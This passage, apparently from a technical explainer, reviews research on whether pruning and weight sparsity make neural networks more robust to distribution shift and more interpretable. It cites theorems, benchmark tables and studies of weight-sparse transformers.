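The strength of this bias depends on how the network is trained. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, used a ten-class version of the same test, among others. The simple feature was misleading in a minority of the training images, so the data contained some evidence against relying on it. Networks trained with a larger learning rate (larger training steps) relied less on the simple feature and did better when it stopped predicting the label. They also kept more of their accuracy when the researchers pruned units. A large learning rate may therefore make a network both easier to prune and more robust, even if pruning itself does nothing for robustness.

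These results fit those for sparse tabular models. Aaronson and colleagues' theorem applies to a sparse rule only if the features the rule uses are stable, and the digit is not a stable feature.

### Fitting noise smoothly takes many parameters

A theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke, from *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), seems to contradict the case for small models more directly. It concerns models that fit noisy training data more closely than the true relation does. Suppose there are n cases with d inputs each, the noise has variance σ², and a model with p parameters has a training error (mean squared error) of at most σ² − ε. Then, up to constants and logarithmic factors, its steepness is at least

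ε√(nd/p).

Steepness (the Lipschitz constant) is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input, so a steep model can be sensitive to tiny disturbances. CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 input values each, so nd is about 154 million. By this formula, a network with 1.5 million parameters has a minimum steepness about ten times that of a network with 154 million. The theorem also requires inputs that vary in many directions, so that a smooth function is nearly constant over most of them. Real images vary in fewer directions than they have pixels, which lowers the number of parameters needed.

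The proof resembles the counting bound for sparse models:

1. Take one function with steepness at most L, chosen before anyone sees the data. Over such inputs its values vary by only about L/√d, so it can match the noise in n cases well enough to gain ε only with a probability of about e^(−ndε²/L²).
2. A class with p parameters contains roughly e^p functions that differ noticeably, ignoring logarithmic factors.
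3. For one of them to succeed, p must therefore be at least about ndε²/L². Solving for L gives the formula.

The theorem's main condition is that a model fits the noise in its training data, which a good sparse model of noisy tabular data does not do. If the best possible model is wrong on 27% of loans, a seven-leaf tree that is wrong on 28% of its training cases has not fitted the noise, and neither has a large network whose training stops at the same error. The theorem therefore explains why a network that memorises noisy labels needs many parameters to stay smooth, but it does not show that accurate prediction requires memorising them. Neither a large nor a small number of parameters guarantees smoothness, since even a small tree's predictions jump at every split.

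Removing weights can also limit how much noise a network fits. *SAFE* (2025) reports that, when some training labels were wrong, the accuracy of networks pruned by a standard method tended to rise, though not steadily, as more weights were removed. An earlier study found that, with 25% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell until 80% of the weights were gone, then rose to 79% with 90% removed and dropped to 77% with 95% removed.

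### Pruned networks on shifted data

Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, tested pruning on five image benchmarks with real shifts. Each benchmark contains several kinds of image, and they trained on all kinds but one, then tested on the one left out. Their method keeps the trained weights fixed and learns which ones to remove. It tends to remove a weight if different kinds of training image would push it in opposite directions. The table gives accuracy on the kind left out, for all five benchmarks and for two of them:

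| Weights removed | Average of five | Photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches | Wildlife cameras in new places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.7% | 85.7% | 54.2% |
| 20% | 65.9% | 85.8% | 53.2% |
| 40% | 65.9% | 87.8% | 51.1% |
| 60% | 63.8% | 87.2% | 48.2% |
| 80% | 62.2% | 86.0% | 46.4% |

On average, removing up to 40% of the weights made almost no difference, and removing 80% lowered the score by 3.5 points. The gain on photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches may not come from sparsity, because learning which weights to remove is a second round of training and the dense network had no equivalent. On the two benchmarks where Sazdar and colleagues tried simply removing the smallest weights, the pruned network never beat the dense one, and removing 80% lowered the scores by 37 and 50 points.

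On a benchmark of household and office objects, the network with 80% of its weights removed was five points less accurate than the dense one on the new kind of image, but more accurate under deliberate attack. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2/255, the pruned network classified 20% of images correctly, compared with 12% for the dense one. Robustness to small attacks is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on a new kind of image.

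In other tests too, sparsity helped only in moderation, if at all. *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (2024) found that networks trained with 10% to 50% of their weights missing can beat dense ones on corrupted images and videos. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that removing weights improves a guaranteed limit on the effect of small disturbances to a control program's inputs, but this does not ensure good performance. In simulations, one walking robot became more robust until about 40% of the weights were gone, while another's robustness collapsed beyond 50%. For language models, *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) found that pruned models did well on tasks that don't require generating text but often failed at those that do.

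### Transformers trained to be readable

Pruning a trained network also does little to make it readable. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) looked for circuits in a vision transformer before and after pruning it. A vision transformer is an image classifier with the type of architecture that language models use, and a circuit is a set of internal parts that reproduces one of the model's decisions when every other part is fixed at its average value. In the unpruned model, the circuit for one class of image contained 15% of the parts, or about 11,000. After Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, the circuits had fewer connections but slightly more parts.

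Training with few nonzero weights from the start works better. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same training loss. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 parts and nine connections.

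Most of a weight-sparse transformer remains hard to interpret. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights and had a language model write a short rule for when each one matters. A weight passed if its rule also worked reliably on new text. In Gao and colleagues' model, 15% of the sampled non-zero weights passed. In another pair of models with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse one and 1.5% in the dense one.

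Limiting the number of active units also makes them easier to interpret. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let at most eight of the 8,192 units in each layer's main processing block be active at a time. Short descriptions of its units predicted whether they would be active in new passages 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many units per layer as the dense model to match its loss.

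Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse-weight models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and use, as dense models of similar capability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser improves readability but worsens predictions. Larger models ease this trade-off, but *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes preserving readability beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights as challenging. So far, readable language models have matched dense ones only at small sizes and with much more computation. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the capability of the best dense ones.

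Some researchers have begun training sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with connections that translate between the two. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead rewrites a trained model's weights in terms of sparse factors. According to Zhang, this gives smaller circuits that reproduce the model equally well. Both approaches use sparsity to explain a dense model, so they would not make that model more robust by themselves.

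The evidence on how weight-sparse transformers behave under distribution shift is limited to a few failures. One of Gao and colleagues' circuits determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. From this they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would distort it. Both changes caused errors in the sparse model, and the long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability. Reading the circuit helped the researchers find these failures, but sparsity did not prevent them.

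No published study appears to compare weight-sparse and dense transformers on a standard set of distribution shifts. A fair test would take a sparse and a dense model that perform equally well on new text from the training source, then compare them on other text, such as code from different projects or later years. It should also include a dense model trained with as much computation as the sparse one, because a developer would otherwise use that model.
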